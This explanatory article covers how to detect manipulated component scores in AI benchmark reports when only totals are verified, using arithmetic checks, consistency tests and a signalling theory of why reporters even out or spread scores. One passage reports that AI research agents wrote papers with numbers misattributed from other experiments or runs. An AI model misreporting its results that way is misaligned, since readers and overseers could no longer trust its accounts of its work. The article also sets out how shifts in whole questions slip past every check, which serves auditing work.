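# Detecting shifted or selected component scores in AI evaluation reports when only totals can be verified

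## What a verified total does and does not reveal

An AI evaluation report describes how well a model did on one or more benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It usually opens with a total, or aggregate score, which is a weighted average of component scores or sometimes their sum. It then lists the component scores, which may be broken down by subject, language, user group or benchmark. A newspaper that ranks models needs only the total, but a clinic that wants a model for medical questions in Swahili needs one particular component.

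The developer has the question, the model's answer, the grade and the category for every item. Readers have only the component scores that the developer published. Suppose they can also verify the total, because an independent tester ran the whole benchmark and released the average. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) points out that leaderboards tend to publish the arithmetic mean across languages or tasks instead of the full set of scores.

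Equal averages can hide quite different results even when nobody has manipulated anything. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two reasoning tasks, on each of which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task used small tables of data, and the other involved judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another.

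### Moving points under a fixed total

Let k be the number of components, xᵢ the true score on component i, and wᵢ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The true total is Σ wᵢxᵢ. The developer reports xᵢ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is whatever the developer added or took away. The reported total is then Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢdᵢ, and it matches the true one exactly when

Σ wᵢdᵢ = 0.

Score shifting is any set of changes to the component scores, not all zero, that satisfies this equation. The equation has k unknowns, so the developer can choose k − 1 of the reported components, within the limits of the scale, and solve for the last.

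Take five equally weighted subjects:

| Subject | True score | Reported score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 86 | −4 |
| B | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| D | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| E | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Average | 80 | 80 | 0 |

A reader who recomputes the average gets 80, as does the independent tester, even though the gap between the best and worst subjects has shrunk from 20 points to 12. The developer could also have reported 94 for A and 66 for E, which would widen the gap to 28 points and leave the average at 80.

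When components have unequal weights, a small change to a heavily weighted score can offset a large change to a lightly weighted one. If English makes up half of a benchmark and a minority language 2%, the developer can add 25 points to the minority language by taking one point off English, and the total stays the same. The scores of the smallest components are therefore the easiest to alter, and the people who rely on those scores are unlikely to learn much from the total.

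Harbaugh, Maxwell and Shue (2018), in *Consistent Good News and Inconsistent Bad News*, formulated the equal-weight version of this condition for company accounts, where a firm's total profit is roughly fixed in a given year but managers have some discretion over which business unit bears the shared costs. They also limited the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|dᵢ|, to a maximum called the distortion budget. The shift in the table uses 8 points of this budget, four down and four up.

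When the total is verified, a developer cannot inflate every component, because raising one reported score requires lowering at least one other. A total near the top of the scale also limits how low any true component score can be. If five equally weighted subjects average 98, none can have a true score below 90, because the other four can contribute at most 100 each. But if they average 80, one subject could have a true score of zero.

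### Trimming, cooking and choosing the questions

Shifting is one form of selective reporting, the wider practice of shaping what readers see. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Shue (2016), in *Consistent Good News and Inconsistent Bad News*, an earlier draft of the same work, trace the distinction between shifting and other forms of selective reporting to the mathematician Charles Babbage, who classified scientific frauds in 1830. Babbage's "trimming" means clipping bits off the observations furthest above the mean and adding them to those that are too small, which leaves the average unchanged. "Cooking" means making many observations and keeping the ones that agree.

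The five-subject table fits Babbage's definition of trimming exactly. Score shifting is slightly broader because it can also move scores apart, as in the report with 94 and 66, while trimming only moves them together. Cooking includes both omitting results and choosing the sample. An AI developer can do either without the other, and a verified total reveals different things about each.

Omission means leaving some results out of the report. If the verified total of 80 covers all five subjects and the developer prints only 90, 84, 80 and 76, a reader who knows the weights can work out the missing 70 by subtraction. If two subjects are missing, the reader can work out only their sum. But if the developer computes the total from only the four printed subjects, it comes to 82.5. An independent check of those four scores confirms that total, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that a fifth subject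 was left out.

The developer chooses the sample earlier, when deciding which questions, languages or users to include in the evaluation, so every printed figure can be correct even if the sample is skewed. NIST separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Verifying the total confirms benchmark accuracy, but if the developer picked favourable questions, that figure is a distorted estimate of generalized accuracy, which is often what the reader cares about.

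Babbage thought trimming (shifting points from high scores to low ones) less harmful than cooking (reporting only selected results), because trimming leaves the average intact. That seems right for readers who want only the average, but a clinic that receives questions in Swahili needs the Swahili score, and either practice would make that score wrong.

### When a shift is an arguable choice

Some shifting involves no dishonesty. Harbaugh and colleagues note that the distortion they study can occur without fraud, through accounting adjustments, data cleaning, or a manager spending more time on one project than on another.

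The simplest equivalent in AI evaluation is how questions are assigned to subjects. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 biology questions and 90 of 100 chemistry questions. Ten of the missed biology questions concern biochemistry and could reasonably count as chemistry. If the developer moves them, biology rises to 70 out of 90, or 77.8%, and chemistry falls to 90 out of 110, or 81.8%, while the overall score stays at 160 out of 200. The move also changes each subject's weight in the total, so a reader who knows the usual number of questions per subject could notice. The choice of prompt can also shift component scores, since a wording that helps in one subject may hurt in another, but the total may then change too.

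Scoring rules leave room for judgement too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers scored an Anthropic model that refused some questions, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted these fallback answers. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that counted them and another that treated each refusal as a failure. Vals AI saw refusal rates close to 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, so the choice of rule matters most for those components. The choice also changes the total, so a reader comparing totals would at least see that the two testers disagreed.

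A statistical test that flags a set of component scores can show at most that they differ from what honest reporting would usually produce, not whether the developer meant to mislead.

### Standard error, size and power

Honestly reported component scores also vary by chance, because each is estimated from a limited number of questions. A 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand items is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations.

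The usual measure of that noise is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger pool. If each answer is simply right or wrong, s is the share of right answers and n the number of questions, then

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n),

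and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Suppose each of the five subjects above has 200 questions. For subject E, with a true score of 70%, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval is about 6 points each way. The 4-point lift to 74 disappears inside it. For the total, based on all 1,000 questions, the standard error is only about 1.3 points. The figure that outsiders can confirm is the most precise one in the report, and the unconfirmed components are the noisy ones.

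For breakdowns, the formula can understate or overstate the uncertainty. It assumes independent questions, but multilingual benchmarks translate the same question many times. On MGSM, a set of 2,500 school maths questions in 250 groups of translations, Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. NIST finds the simple formula too pessimistic when the target is accuracy on the fixed questions, because the choice of questions then adds no random error. An outsider who can put exactly the same questions to the model therefore faces less noise than one who has to write new ones.

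The null hypothesis here is that the developer reported the components honestly, and a statistical test rejects it when the data would be too unusual if it were true. The test's size is how often it rejects an honest report, commonly set at 5%, and its power is how often it rejects a manipulated one. Power rises with the amount of manipulation and the number of questions, and it is often lower than people expect. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, at a size of 5%, takes about 969 questions. In a second example, with 198 questions and one answer per question from each model, the smallest difference detectable with the same size and power is 13.2 points. Drawing ten answers per question lowers it to 7.5 points. HumanEval, a Python coding benchmark, has 164 questions, fewer than either example.

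A test can have an acceptable false-positive rate and still be nearly useless for identifying real differences. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. The usual procedure reported a difference only 2.5% of the time when both sets of answers came from the same system. But with one model as judge, it ranked neighbouring systems in the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to chance. Safety testing has the same problem with rare events. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated that eight test suites had between 14.9% and 59.3% power to detect a halving of a 1% rate of harmful answers.

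Because Σ wᵢdᵢ = 0, the reported total is the same whether or not the developer shifted scores. Any test based on the total alone therefore rejects shifted reports exactly as often as honest ones, so its power equals its size. A test with a size of 5% flags 5% of shifted reports, by chance. Collecting more questions, which normally raises power, does not help such a test detect shifting.

### An experiment with cancelling errors

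An October 2026 simulation shows the same limitation in a related problem. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined which audits could find errors in confidence scores, a system's estimates of how likely each of its answers is to be correct, when those errors run in opposite directions for two subgroups of questions.

Each simulated question received a confidence of either 35% or 65% and belonged, with equal chance, to one of two subgroups. In one subgroup the true chance of a correct answer was higher than the stated confidence by a fixed amount, and in the other it was lower by the same amount. At each confidence level, then, the errors cancelled on average. Dey and colleagues compared a test that used only the confidence level with one that used subgroup membership and one that used both. They ran 37 configurations, each 2,000 times, with a nominal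 size of 5%. A selection of the rejection rates:

| Error in each subgroup (points) | Graded questions | Confidence only | Subgroup only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 4.60% | 5.00% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 100 | 4.90% | 19.40% | 12.65% |
| 5 | 500 | 5.40% | 65.40% | 44.45% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5.80% | 99.80% | 97.90% |
| 10 | 500 | 4.55% | 99.75% | 97.35% |
| 35 | 2,000 | 4.95% | 100% | 100% |

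The last row shows an extreme case. Among questions with a stated confidence of 65%, the system answered all of one subgroup correctly and only 30% of the other. The confidence-only test still rejected the system only about one time in twenty, as often as it would reject a system perfectly calibrated in both subgroups.

That test worked correctly, because its null hypothesis, that errors average out at each confidence level, was true. It did better than the others when Dey and colleagues distorted the confidence scores and left the subgroups alone. With 500 questions, it rejected 67.70% of the time, against 55.75% for the test that used both confidence and subgroups and 5.35% for the subgroup test. Each test can detect only the kinds of error that its inputs reveal, and Dey and colleagues warn that a failure to reject does not guarantee that the remaining error is small.

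Simulations of this sort make the auditor's task easier because the auditor knows the subgroups in advance. Results on real language-model answers were similar but less clear. After one method of correcting the confidence scores, tests that used further features of the answers rejected in all 30 datasets, tests that used only the scores rejected in 7, and more conservative tests rejected in none. The audits also found one group of 510 answers with an average confidence of about 92%, of which only about 1% were correct. Nearly all of these answers had hit a length limit.

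The auditors found that group because they had individually graded answers and could sort them by length. The reader of an evaluation report has only the developer's own summary of the graded answers and category labels, and a total that would be the same after any shift.

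## Arithmetic checks on reported components and totals

Some reported scores are arithmetically impossible. If each answer is marked right or wrong, a score on n questions is the number of right answers divided by n, so only n + 1 scores are possible. Suppose a developer reports 87.5% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. That score would require 143.5 right answers. The nearest possible scores are 87.2%, for 143 right answers, and 87.8%, for 144.

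A reader can apply this check without knowing how scores usually behave. If the reader has the right number of questions and allows for rounding, an honest, correctly calculated score never fails the check, so its size (false positive rate) is zero.

### Scores that no whole number of answers can give

The idea comes from psychology, where *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) applied it to averages of questionnaire answers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Say 52 people rate a story from 1 to 7, and an article gives their mean rating as 6.28. Multiplying 6.28 by 52 gives 326.56, but the ratings are whole numbers, so their sum must be a whole number. A sum of 326 gives a mean of 6.27 and a sum of 327 gives 6.29, so no set of 52 ratings has a mean of 6.28. Percentages work the same way. Another of the paper's examples, 29.1% of 847 people, is impossible because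 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

The chance of catching an invented figure depends on the number of questions and on how many decimals the developer reports. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place, from 0.0 to 100.0. Only 165 of them are possible on HumanEval, so a figure picked at random passes the check about one time in six. With 847 questions about 85% of them pass, and with 1,000 or more they all pass. A set of invented figures is less likely to pass than a single one. Brown and Heathers give the example of six mistyped means that each have a 75% chance of passing, where all six pass only 17.8% of the time.

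The check is therefore strongest on small components, which are also the easiest to alter while keeping the total fixed. The score on a language with 20 questions must be a multiple of 5%. But if the developer draws ten answers to each question and averages their scores, the denominator is ten times larger. For HumanEval it becomes 1,640, which makes every one-decimal percentage possible. Partial credit can have a similar effect.

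Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71, of which 36 contained at least one impossible figure. They requested the data for the 21 more serious cases and received it for nine, all of which contained reporting errors. Most of the errors had mundane causes. Some authors had misstated the sample size or overlooked missing answers, and one had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet. In one case, Brown and Heathers had mistaken an average of several questions for a single question, but the article had other errors.

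### Several scores from one set of answers

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, extended this reasoning to reports that give several scores for the same test. In binary classification, a system sorts cases into two groups, such as scans with a tumour (positive) and without one (negative). Sensitivity is the share of positive cases it gets right, specificity is the share of negative cases it gets right, and accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right. With P positive and N negative cases,

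accuracy = (P × sensitivity + N × specificity) / (P + N).

Accuracy is thus a total with two component scores, and P and N set their weights.

The method requires the reported scores, the rounding uncertainty and a description of the experiment, including P and N. With ordinary rounding, the true value behind a reported 0.945 could be anything from 0.9445 to 0.9455. If the researchers might have always rounded up or always rounded down, the range is 0.944 to 0.946.

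Let a be the number of positive cases the system got right and b the number of negative cases it got right. The simplest check is to try every possible pair of a and b, calculate the scores each pair would give, and see whether any pair's scores all fall within the reported ranges. If none do, the scores and the description cannot both be correct. This works for up to about 10,000 cases. For larger test sets, Fazekas and Kovács use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For each value of a, they rearrange the formula for each score to find the range in which b must lie, then look for a whole number that falls in all the ranges. The computer then has to try only the values of a, or only those of b if b has fewer possible values.

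One of their examples has 40 positive cases, 70 negative cases and a reported accuracy of 0.927. An accuracy between 0.926 and 0.928 on 110 cases means that between 101.86 and 102.08 cases were classified correctly, so the number must be 102. If 30 of those were positive, the other 72 would have to be negative, but there are only 70 negative cases. If the report also gave a sensitivity of 0.75, which requires exactly 30 correctly classified positive cases, the two scores could not both be right, even though either could occur on its own.

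Averaged scores are harder to check. Researchers often split their data into parts, called folds, and test the system on each fold after training it on the others. If they pool the answers from all folds before calculating the scores, the method for a single test set still works. If they instead average the scores from each fold, every fold has its own unknown a and b, and five folds with about 10 positive and 10 negative cases each allow roughly 10 billion combinations.

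Fazekas and Kovács check the scores without listing every possibility. They write the reported ranges as inequalities and use integer linear programming, a standard technique for checking whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of linear conditions. This works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two, but not for scores whose formulas divide one unknown by another. In their example with five folds of about 300 cases, an average accuracy of 0.8290 is compatible with the other reported scores, but 0.8280 is not.

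A plain average of accuracy over several AI benchmarks has the same form as an average over cross-validation folds. Kovács and Fazekas (2023) released *mlscorecheck*, free software with 17 test functions, six of them for multiclass classification.

### Errors in published results

The clearest case concerns predicting premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. Several teams had reported near-perfect results on a data set with 38 positive and 262 negative cases. One paper reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%. With those case counts, sensitivity and specificity, the formula above gives an accuracy of about 96.6%, roughly two points higher than reported. The paper did not describe how the cases were divided into five folds, so Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 possible divisions and found none consistent with the reported scores.

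The paper did mention that its authors had generated artificial cases, bringing the number of positive cases to 244. With 244 in the formula, the accuracy comes to about 94.5%, and Fazekas and Kovács found a division into folds that fits the reported scores. The authors had probably tested their system on artificial cases that closely resembled its training data, which would explain the near-perfect results. An earlier team had reached the same conclusion about 11 papers, but had to rebuild all 11 methods to do so. Here the total and its components were enough to work out which weights the authors had used.

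Papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina disagreed about which pixels to count. About 30% of the pixels lie outside the circular part of the image that shows the eye, and any system can correctly mark them as "not a vessel", so counting them raises accuracy and specificity. Fazekas and Kovács checked 100 papers and found that about 30% of the scores were consistent with neither way of counting. Each of the remaining scores was consistent with exactly one, and the papers had been ranking the two kinds against each other.

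Fazekas and Kovács also examined ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to check. Of 139 sets of scores, 30 were inconsistent. Twenty of these came from one paper, where some accuracy figures were higher than both sensitivity and specificity. This is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Another four came from a paper with an unusual weighting, and were consistent once Fazekas and Kovács allowed for it. The remaining six looked like typing errors.

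Fazekas and Kovács describe the inconsistencies they find as certain. The arithmetic is certain, but the unusual weighting shows that the mistake can be in the reader's assumptions about the experiment.

Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, examined 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. The papers gave too little information to check 29% of the results. Of those that could be checked, 15% were inconsistent (262 results, spread over 16 papers). The true rate may be somewhat lower, because their tool ignores averaging over folds and, according to Fazekas and Kovács, can raise false alarms as a result. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, judged that almost half of 101 more recent papers in this field would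 be hard to reproduce from what they disclosed.

A failed check is weak evidence of dishonesty because careless errors are common. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes 20 mismatches between software engineering papers and the code and data their authors released. The mismatches affected 13 papers, 57% of those studied, and all 13 had earned a badge for reusable materials. Four were rounding errors.

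### How far a total limits its components

Suppose outsiders have verified a total T, in per cent, and component i has weight wᵢ. The other components can each score anywhere from 0 to 100. The true score xᵢ must therefore satisfy

(T − 100(1 − wᵢ)) / wᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ T / wᵢ,

as well as lying between 0 and 100 itself.

If English makes up half of a benchmark's questions and a minority language makes up 2%, a total score of 80% means the English score must be at least 60%, but the minority-language score could be anything. If the total is 98%, the English score must be at least 96%, but the minority-language score could still be zero, because all the wrong answers could be in that language.

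When every question counts equally, the total sets a lower limit above zero on a component's score only if the component has more questions than the model got wrong on the whole benchmark. It sets an upper limit below 100% only if the component has more questions than the model got right on the whole benchmark. Few small components meet either condition. Outsiders can tighten the limits by re-running some of the other components and subtracting those results from the total.

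### Adding a second verified total

A second total with different weights is much more useful. Many reports could give both an item-weighted average, which counts every question equally, and a subject-weighted average, which counts every subject equally. If outsiders can verify both, a shift in component scores must leave both averages unchanged to pass this check.

Moving four right answers from a subject with 400 questions to one with 100, for example, leaves the item-weighted average alone but raises the subject-weighted one. No shift between just two subjects of different sizes can keep both averages fixed. With three subjects it is possible but expensive:

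| Subject | Questions | True right answers | Reported right answers | True score | Reported score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 60 | 64 | 60% | 64% |
| B | 200 | 160 | 148 | 80% | 74% |
| C | 400 | 340 | 348 | 85% | 87% |
| Item-weighted average | 700 | 560 | 560 | 80% | 80% |
| Subject-weighted average | | | | 75% | 75% |

The developer now has to take 6 points off B and add 2 points to C, whether or not that supports the claims it wants to make. Any shift among these three subjects that preserves both averages must take three right answers from B and add two to C for each one added to A, or do the reverse. A third independent total would rule out any shift.

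With k components and m independent verified totals, the developer can choose k − m of the reported scores, and the totals then determine the other m. If all subjects have the same number of questions, the average over subjects equals the average over questions, so the two don't count as independent totals. If the subjects are nearly equal in size, rounding can hide the difference between the averages. In the five-fold example from Fazekas and Kovács, the two ways of averaging sensitivity give 0.7391 and 0.7390.

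Rounding also makes each total less exact. On a benchmark with 14,000 questions, a percentage total rounded to one decimal place matches about 14 different numbers of right answers, so the developer could add a few right answers, without taking any away, and not change the printed total.

A score that is not a simple average can also serve as a second total. In an example from Kovács and Fazekas, a system correctly classifies 81 of 100 positive cases and 850 of 1,000 negative cases. Its accuracy is 0.8464 and its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of cases labelled positive that are positive, is 0.4894. If someone moves five correct answers from the positive cases to the negative ones, sensitivity falls to 0.76 and specificity rises to 0.855. Accuracy stays the same, but F1 drops to 0.4735. An outsider who verified both accuracy and F1 could work out the true components exactly.

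Totals for overlapping groups are partly redundant and can leave many component scores free to shift. Suppose a benchmark covers 10 subjects in 5 languages, and outsiders can verify the total for each subject and each language. Those 15 totals give only 14 independent conditions, because the subject totals and the language totals add up to the same overall figure. The 50 component scores therefore still have 36 degrees of freedom. For example, the developer could move one correct answer from biology in English to biology in Swahili, and one from chemistry in Swahili to chemistry in English, without changing any of the 15 totals.

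### The "other" category

These checks assume that the printed components make up the whole total. That assumption often fails in company accounts. US companies report profit separately for their main business units, or segments, but they may measure segment profit the way their managers do internally. *Managers' Segment Financial Reporting Choice* (Alfonso, Hollie and Yu, 2012) compared the sum of segment profits with the company's profit in 3,858 annual reports from 1999 to 2006. The two figures differed in 3,491 reports. The segment sum was higher in 2,402 of these and lower in 1,089.

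The gaps were often large. In the 2,402 reports where segment profits added up to more than the company's profit, segment profits averaged 10.7% of the company's assets, while company profit averaged 7.5%. Most of what goes into such gaps is legitimate, including segments too small to report, costs that managers have not assigned to any segment, and differences between internal and official measures of profit. At Dover, an industrial manufacturer, the gap in 2010 consisted of head-office expenses, interest and taxes. Still, a manager can make a segment look better by leaving some of its costs unassigned, without making any other segment look worse.

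An AI developer can do the same with an "other" category. For example, a model might score 80% on each of five named subjects with 180 questions each, and 80% on 100 questions labelled "other". If the developer moves 45 correct answers from "other" to the named subjects, nine to each, all five rise to 85%, "other" falls to 35%, and the total stays at 80%. This inflates every score that readers are likely to look at. A reader can recover the 35% by subtraction only if the report gives the number of questions in each category.

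Accounting rules require companies to explain this gap. According to Deloitte's *C.5 Other Matters*, a company must leave "all other" out of its segment total and then reconcile that total with the profit of the whole company. A November 2023 rule change addressed a similar problem within each segment by requiring companies to give an amount for "other segment items" and explain what it contains, according to Forvis Mazars' *FASB Mandates New Segment Details for Public Companies in 2024*. The fix is partial because, as BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures* notes, companies do not have to match the new expense details to the expense lines in their overall accounts. An AI report could similarly give the number of questions and correct answers in "other" and list what those questions cover.

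### Shifts in whole questions

A developer who moves a whole number of correct answers from one subject to another passes all of these checks. In the earlier five-subject example, with 200 questions per subject, the developer moves eight correct answers from A to E. Both new scores are possible, both lie within the limits set by the total, and the item-weighted and subject-weighted averages stay at 80%.

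In the invented study that opens Brown and Heathers' article, a researcher adds 0.40 to the mean rating of a group of 28 people and subtracts 0.40 from the mean of a group of 27. The GRIM test flags both results because the ratings are whole numbers, but the changes correspond to 11.2 and 10.8 rating points. Both means would have passed if the researcher had taken slightly more care and moved 11 whole points from one group to the other.

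A real score reported in the wrong place can also pass an arithmetic check, because a score from another run with the same number of questions is still a whole number of right answers divided by n. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

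In 2001 the energy company Enron moved much of its retail business into its wholesale segment. US regulators alleged that it did so to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in retail losses. Alfonso and colleagues cite the case as an extreme example of managers using their discretion over segments. Moving the losses between segments left the company's total profit unchanged, so adding up the segments would not have revealed the shift.

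## Why a reporter would shift scores between components

Shifting scores between components by whole questions passes every arithmetic check, so detecting it requires other evidence, such as a pattern that reporters have a reason to create. It is not obvious that they have one, since a developer judged on the total seems to gain nothing from a shift that leaves the total unchanged.

Harbaugh and colleagues offered an explanation in a May 2017 working paper, which Maxwell's *Brief Descriptions of some of my current work in progress* still lists as unfinished. Readers use the components to decide how much to trust the total, and a manager wants them to trust a good total and doubt a bad one. Company statements from 2015 seem to fit this explanation. Walmart, which was doing well, stressed that its units made consistent contributions. Hewlett-Packard, after sharp declines in five of its six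 units, highlighted the strong performance of one.

### How readers judge the noise

In the theory, a manager of ability q runs n projects, and the result of project i is

xᵢ = q + εᵢ,

where the errors εᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. In an AI report, q would be a system's general ability and xᵢ its score on one subject. Readers start with a belief about q centred on μ. After seeing the results, they settle on an estimate somewhere between μ and the average result, x̄.

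How close they come to x̄ depends on how noisy they think the results are. They don't know the variance of the errors, so they have to infer it from how much the results vary, which the standard deviation s measures. If they did know the variance, s would be irrelevant, because x̄ would contain all the information in the results about q.

Results that agree suggest small errors, so x̄ looks like a more precise estimate of q, and readers move their own estimate further from μ. A smaller spread therefore raises their estimate of q if x̄ is above μ and lowers it if x̄ is below μ.

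Harbaugh and colleagues prove the second step for initial beliefs that are symmetric around μ, with a single peak and no heavy tails. Without conditions of this kind, a result above μ can lower the reader's estimate.

Their main example has four projects with true results (0, 1, 2, 3). Readers initially expect an ability of 0, with a standard deviation of 2, and know almost nothing about the size of the errors. The manager can move one unit from one project to another. Solving their formula numerically gives the estimates in the last column:

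| Report | Mean | Standard deviation | Readers' estimate of ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1, 2, 3), the true results | 1.5 | √5/2 ≈ 1.12 | 1.27 |
| (1, 1, 2, 2) | 1.5 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1.43 |
| (−1, 1, 2, 4) | 1.5 | √13/2 ≈ 1.80 | 1.07 |

Shifting score from the best project to the worst raises the estimate by 0.16, and the reverse shift lowers it by 0.20. If the true results are instead (−3, −2, −1, 0), these effects reverse direction. Honest reporting then gives an estimate of −1.27. The manager can raise it to −1.07 by reporting (−4, −2, −1, 1), while evening out the results to (−2, −2, −1, −1) would lower it to −1.43.

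Some experiments suggest that people trust consistent evidence more, though they used simple perceptual tasks. In *Confidence guides priority between forthcoming tasks*, 29 participants gave average confidence ratings of 89.1 when the evidence was weaker but less variable and 85.6 when it was stronger but more variable, even though the researchers had matched performance in the two conditions. *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments* (de Gardelle and Mamassian, 2015) made a similar comparison with moving dots. Each person had a marked preference for one condition that persisted a week later, but not everyone preferred the same one. Readers of evaluation reports may differ in the same way, in which case a reporter with a mixed audience would gain less from changing the spread of component scores.

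### Why the extreme components are worth moving

Raising any single result by one unit raises the mean by 1/n, whichever result it is. The effect on the spread is different for each. Using the common definition s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1), and differentiating, gives

ds/dxᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/((n − 1)s).

(The table divides by n instead of n − 1, which rescales s but doesn't affect which report has the larger spread.)

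The formula is negative for results below the mean and positive for results above it, and its size grows with distance from the mean. Raising the lowest result therefore reduces the spread fastest, and raising the highest increases it fastest. Lowering a result has the opposite effect, so a reporter who has to keep the mean fixed changes the spread most per point by moving points between the highest and lowest results.

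In the example, moving half a unit from the best project to the worst gives (0.5, 1, 2, 2.5) and cuts the standard deviation from 1.12 to 0.79. Moving half a unit from the second-best to the second-worst gives (0, 1.5, 1.5, 3) and cuts the standard deviation only to 1.06.

The manager must keep the mean fixed and stay within the distortion budget B, which counts points taken away as well as points added. With bad news, the best strategy is to take B/2 from the lowest result and add it to the highest, leaving the others alone. With good news, the manager works inwards from both ends. The lowest result rises until it meets the next lowest, after which the two rise together, and the same happens in reverse at the top. For the true results (0, 1, 2, 3):

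| Distortion budget | Best report |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| 3 | (1.25, 1.25, 1.75, 1.75) |
| 4 or more | (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) |

Critics have reason to focus on the same components. Someone who wants to discredit a generally good set of results does best by making the worst result look worse, because this lowers the mean and also makes the others look less reliable. Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that results that go against the overall picture are a good place to look for distortion.

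### When readers expect shifting

Harbaugh and colleagues show that shifting can continue even when readers know about it. The case of two projects with a budget of 1 is enough to show why.

Suppose the news is good and the true results of two projects differ by 1.8. The manager moves half a unit from the better project to the worse one and reports a gap of 0.8. Readers who expect this add 1 back and recover the true gap. But if the manager reported the true gap of 1.8, they would still add 1 and conclude it was 2.8. So although shifting doesn't fool readers, the manager keeps doing it because an honest report would make the results look less consistent than they were.

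When the news is bad, readers correct in the opposite direction. A manager whose true results differ by 0.4 reports a gap of 1.4, and readers subtract 1. Since every such manager widens the gap by 1, no report should show a gap smaller than 1. If one does, readers in the theory assume the worst case, that the true results were identical, so the manager gains nothing by reporting the true gap of 0.4.

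Readers can fully undo the distortion of bad news because each true gap leads to a different report. They can't always do so with good news, because every manager whose true gap is 1 or less reports two identical results, and readers can tell only that the gap was between 0 and 1. In a July 2018 presentation, Harbaugh and colleagues compared this to standard "signal jamming" models, in which people distort a signal although everyone expects it; here, some information is also lost.

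The correction works only if readers know the size of the budget and believe that managers use it this way. Readers of an AI report would rarely know how many points a developer could have moved. Harbaugh and colleagues also prove only that this behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it, and leave open whether other equilibria exist. If readers think that some managers always report honestly, very consistent good news looks suspicious, and managers have less incentive to produce it.

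The July 2018 presentation ended with the question of whether real readers are naive or sophisticated. Testing for shifting doesn't require knowing which, because the manager's best strategy is the same either way.

### The testable prediction

Under honest reporting, the symmetry assumptions make the expected spread the same whether x̄ is a given distance above μ or below it. Shifting reduces the spread when x̄ is above μ (good news) and increases it when x̄ is below μ (bad news). The spread comparison therefore tests whether the average standard deviation of the reported results is higher when the news is bad, as it should be if scores are being shifted.

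The difference depends on the budget, B. If the true gap between two projects is always larger than B, the reported gap is the true gap minus B after good news and the true gap plus B after bad news. If the true gaps are similar in both cases, the average reported gaps differ by about 2B.

A single report can't show this, because its four scores may really be similar. The test needs many reports, some above expectations and some below, and a good estimate of what readers expected. If a tester puts a fifth of the reports in each group on the wrong side of μ, some narrowed gaps count as bad news and some widened gaps count as good news, so the expected difference falls from 2B to 1.2B.

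The theory predicts that the spread drops suddenly at μ rather than declining steadily as the news improves, because a manager whose total only just beats expectations already wants to use the whole budget to reduce the spread. In practice, errors in measuring expectations would smooth out the drop. For company accounts, Harbaugh and colleagues used the previous year's profit as the expected level and found that the spread of unit profits, relative to a benchmark based on sales, was about 11% lower in good years.

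### How well the assumptions fit

Symmetry is doubtful for scores capped at 100%, because a high total leaves the components little room to differ. Random error also shrinks near 100%. On 200 questions, the standard error falls from about 3.2 points at a score of 70% to 1.5 at 95%. Even without shifting, reports with high totals would therefore often have smaller spreads, the same pattern that shifting produces.

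The basic theory also treats the components as exchangeable, so that a gap between two results reflects only error. Benchmark subjects aren't exchangeable. If every system does worse in physics than in history, readers expect a gap, and a report without one would look odd. The theory makes more sense if xᵢ is the score on a subject minus the score readers would expect there.

Unequal size is less of a problem. Harbaugh and colleagues extend the theory to business units of different sizes by weighting the mean and standard deviation, assuming that larger units have proportionally smaller error variances. Moving a fixed cost changes a large unit's profit rate less, but that unit counts for more in the weighted figures, so the two effects cancel. In a benchmark, moving one right answer into a subject therefore changes the weighted spread by an amount that depends on how far the subject's score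 is from the average, not on how many questions the subject has.

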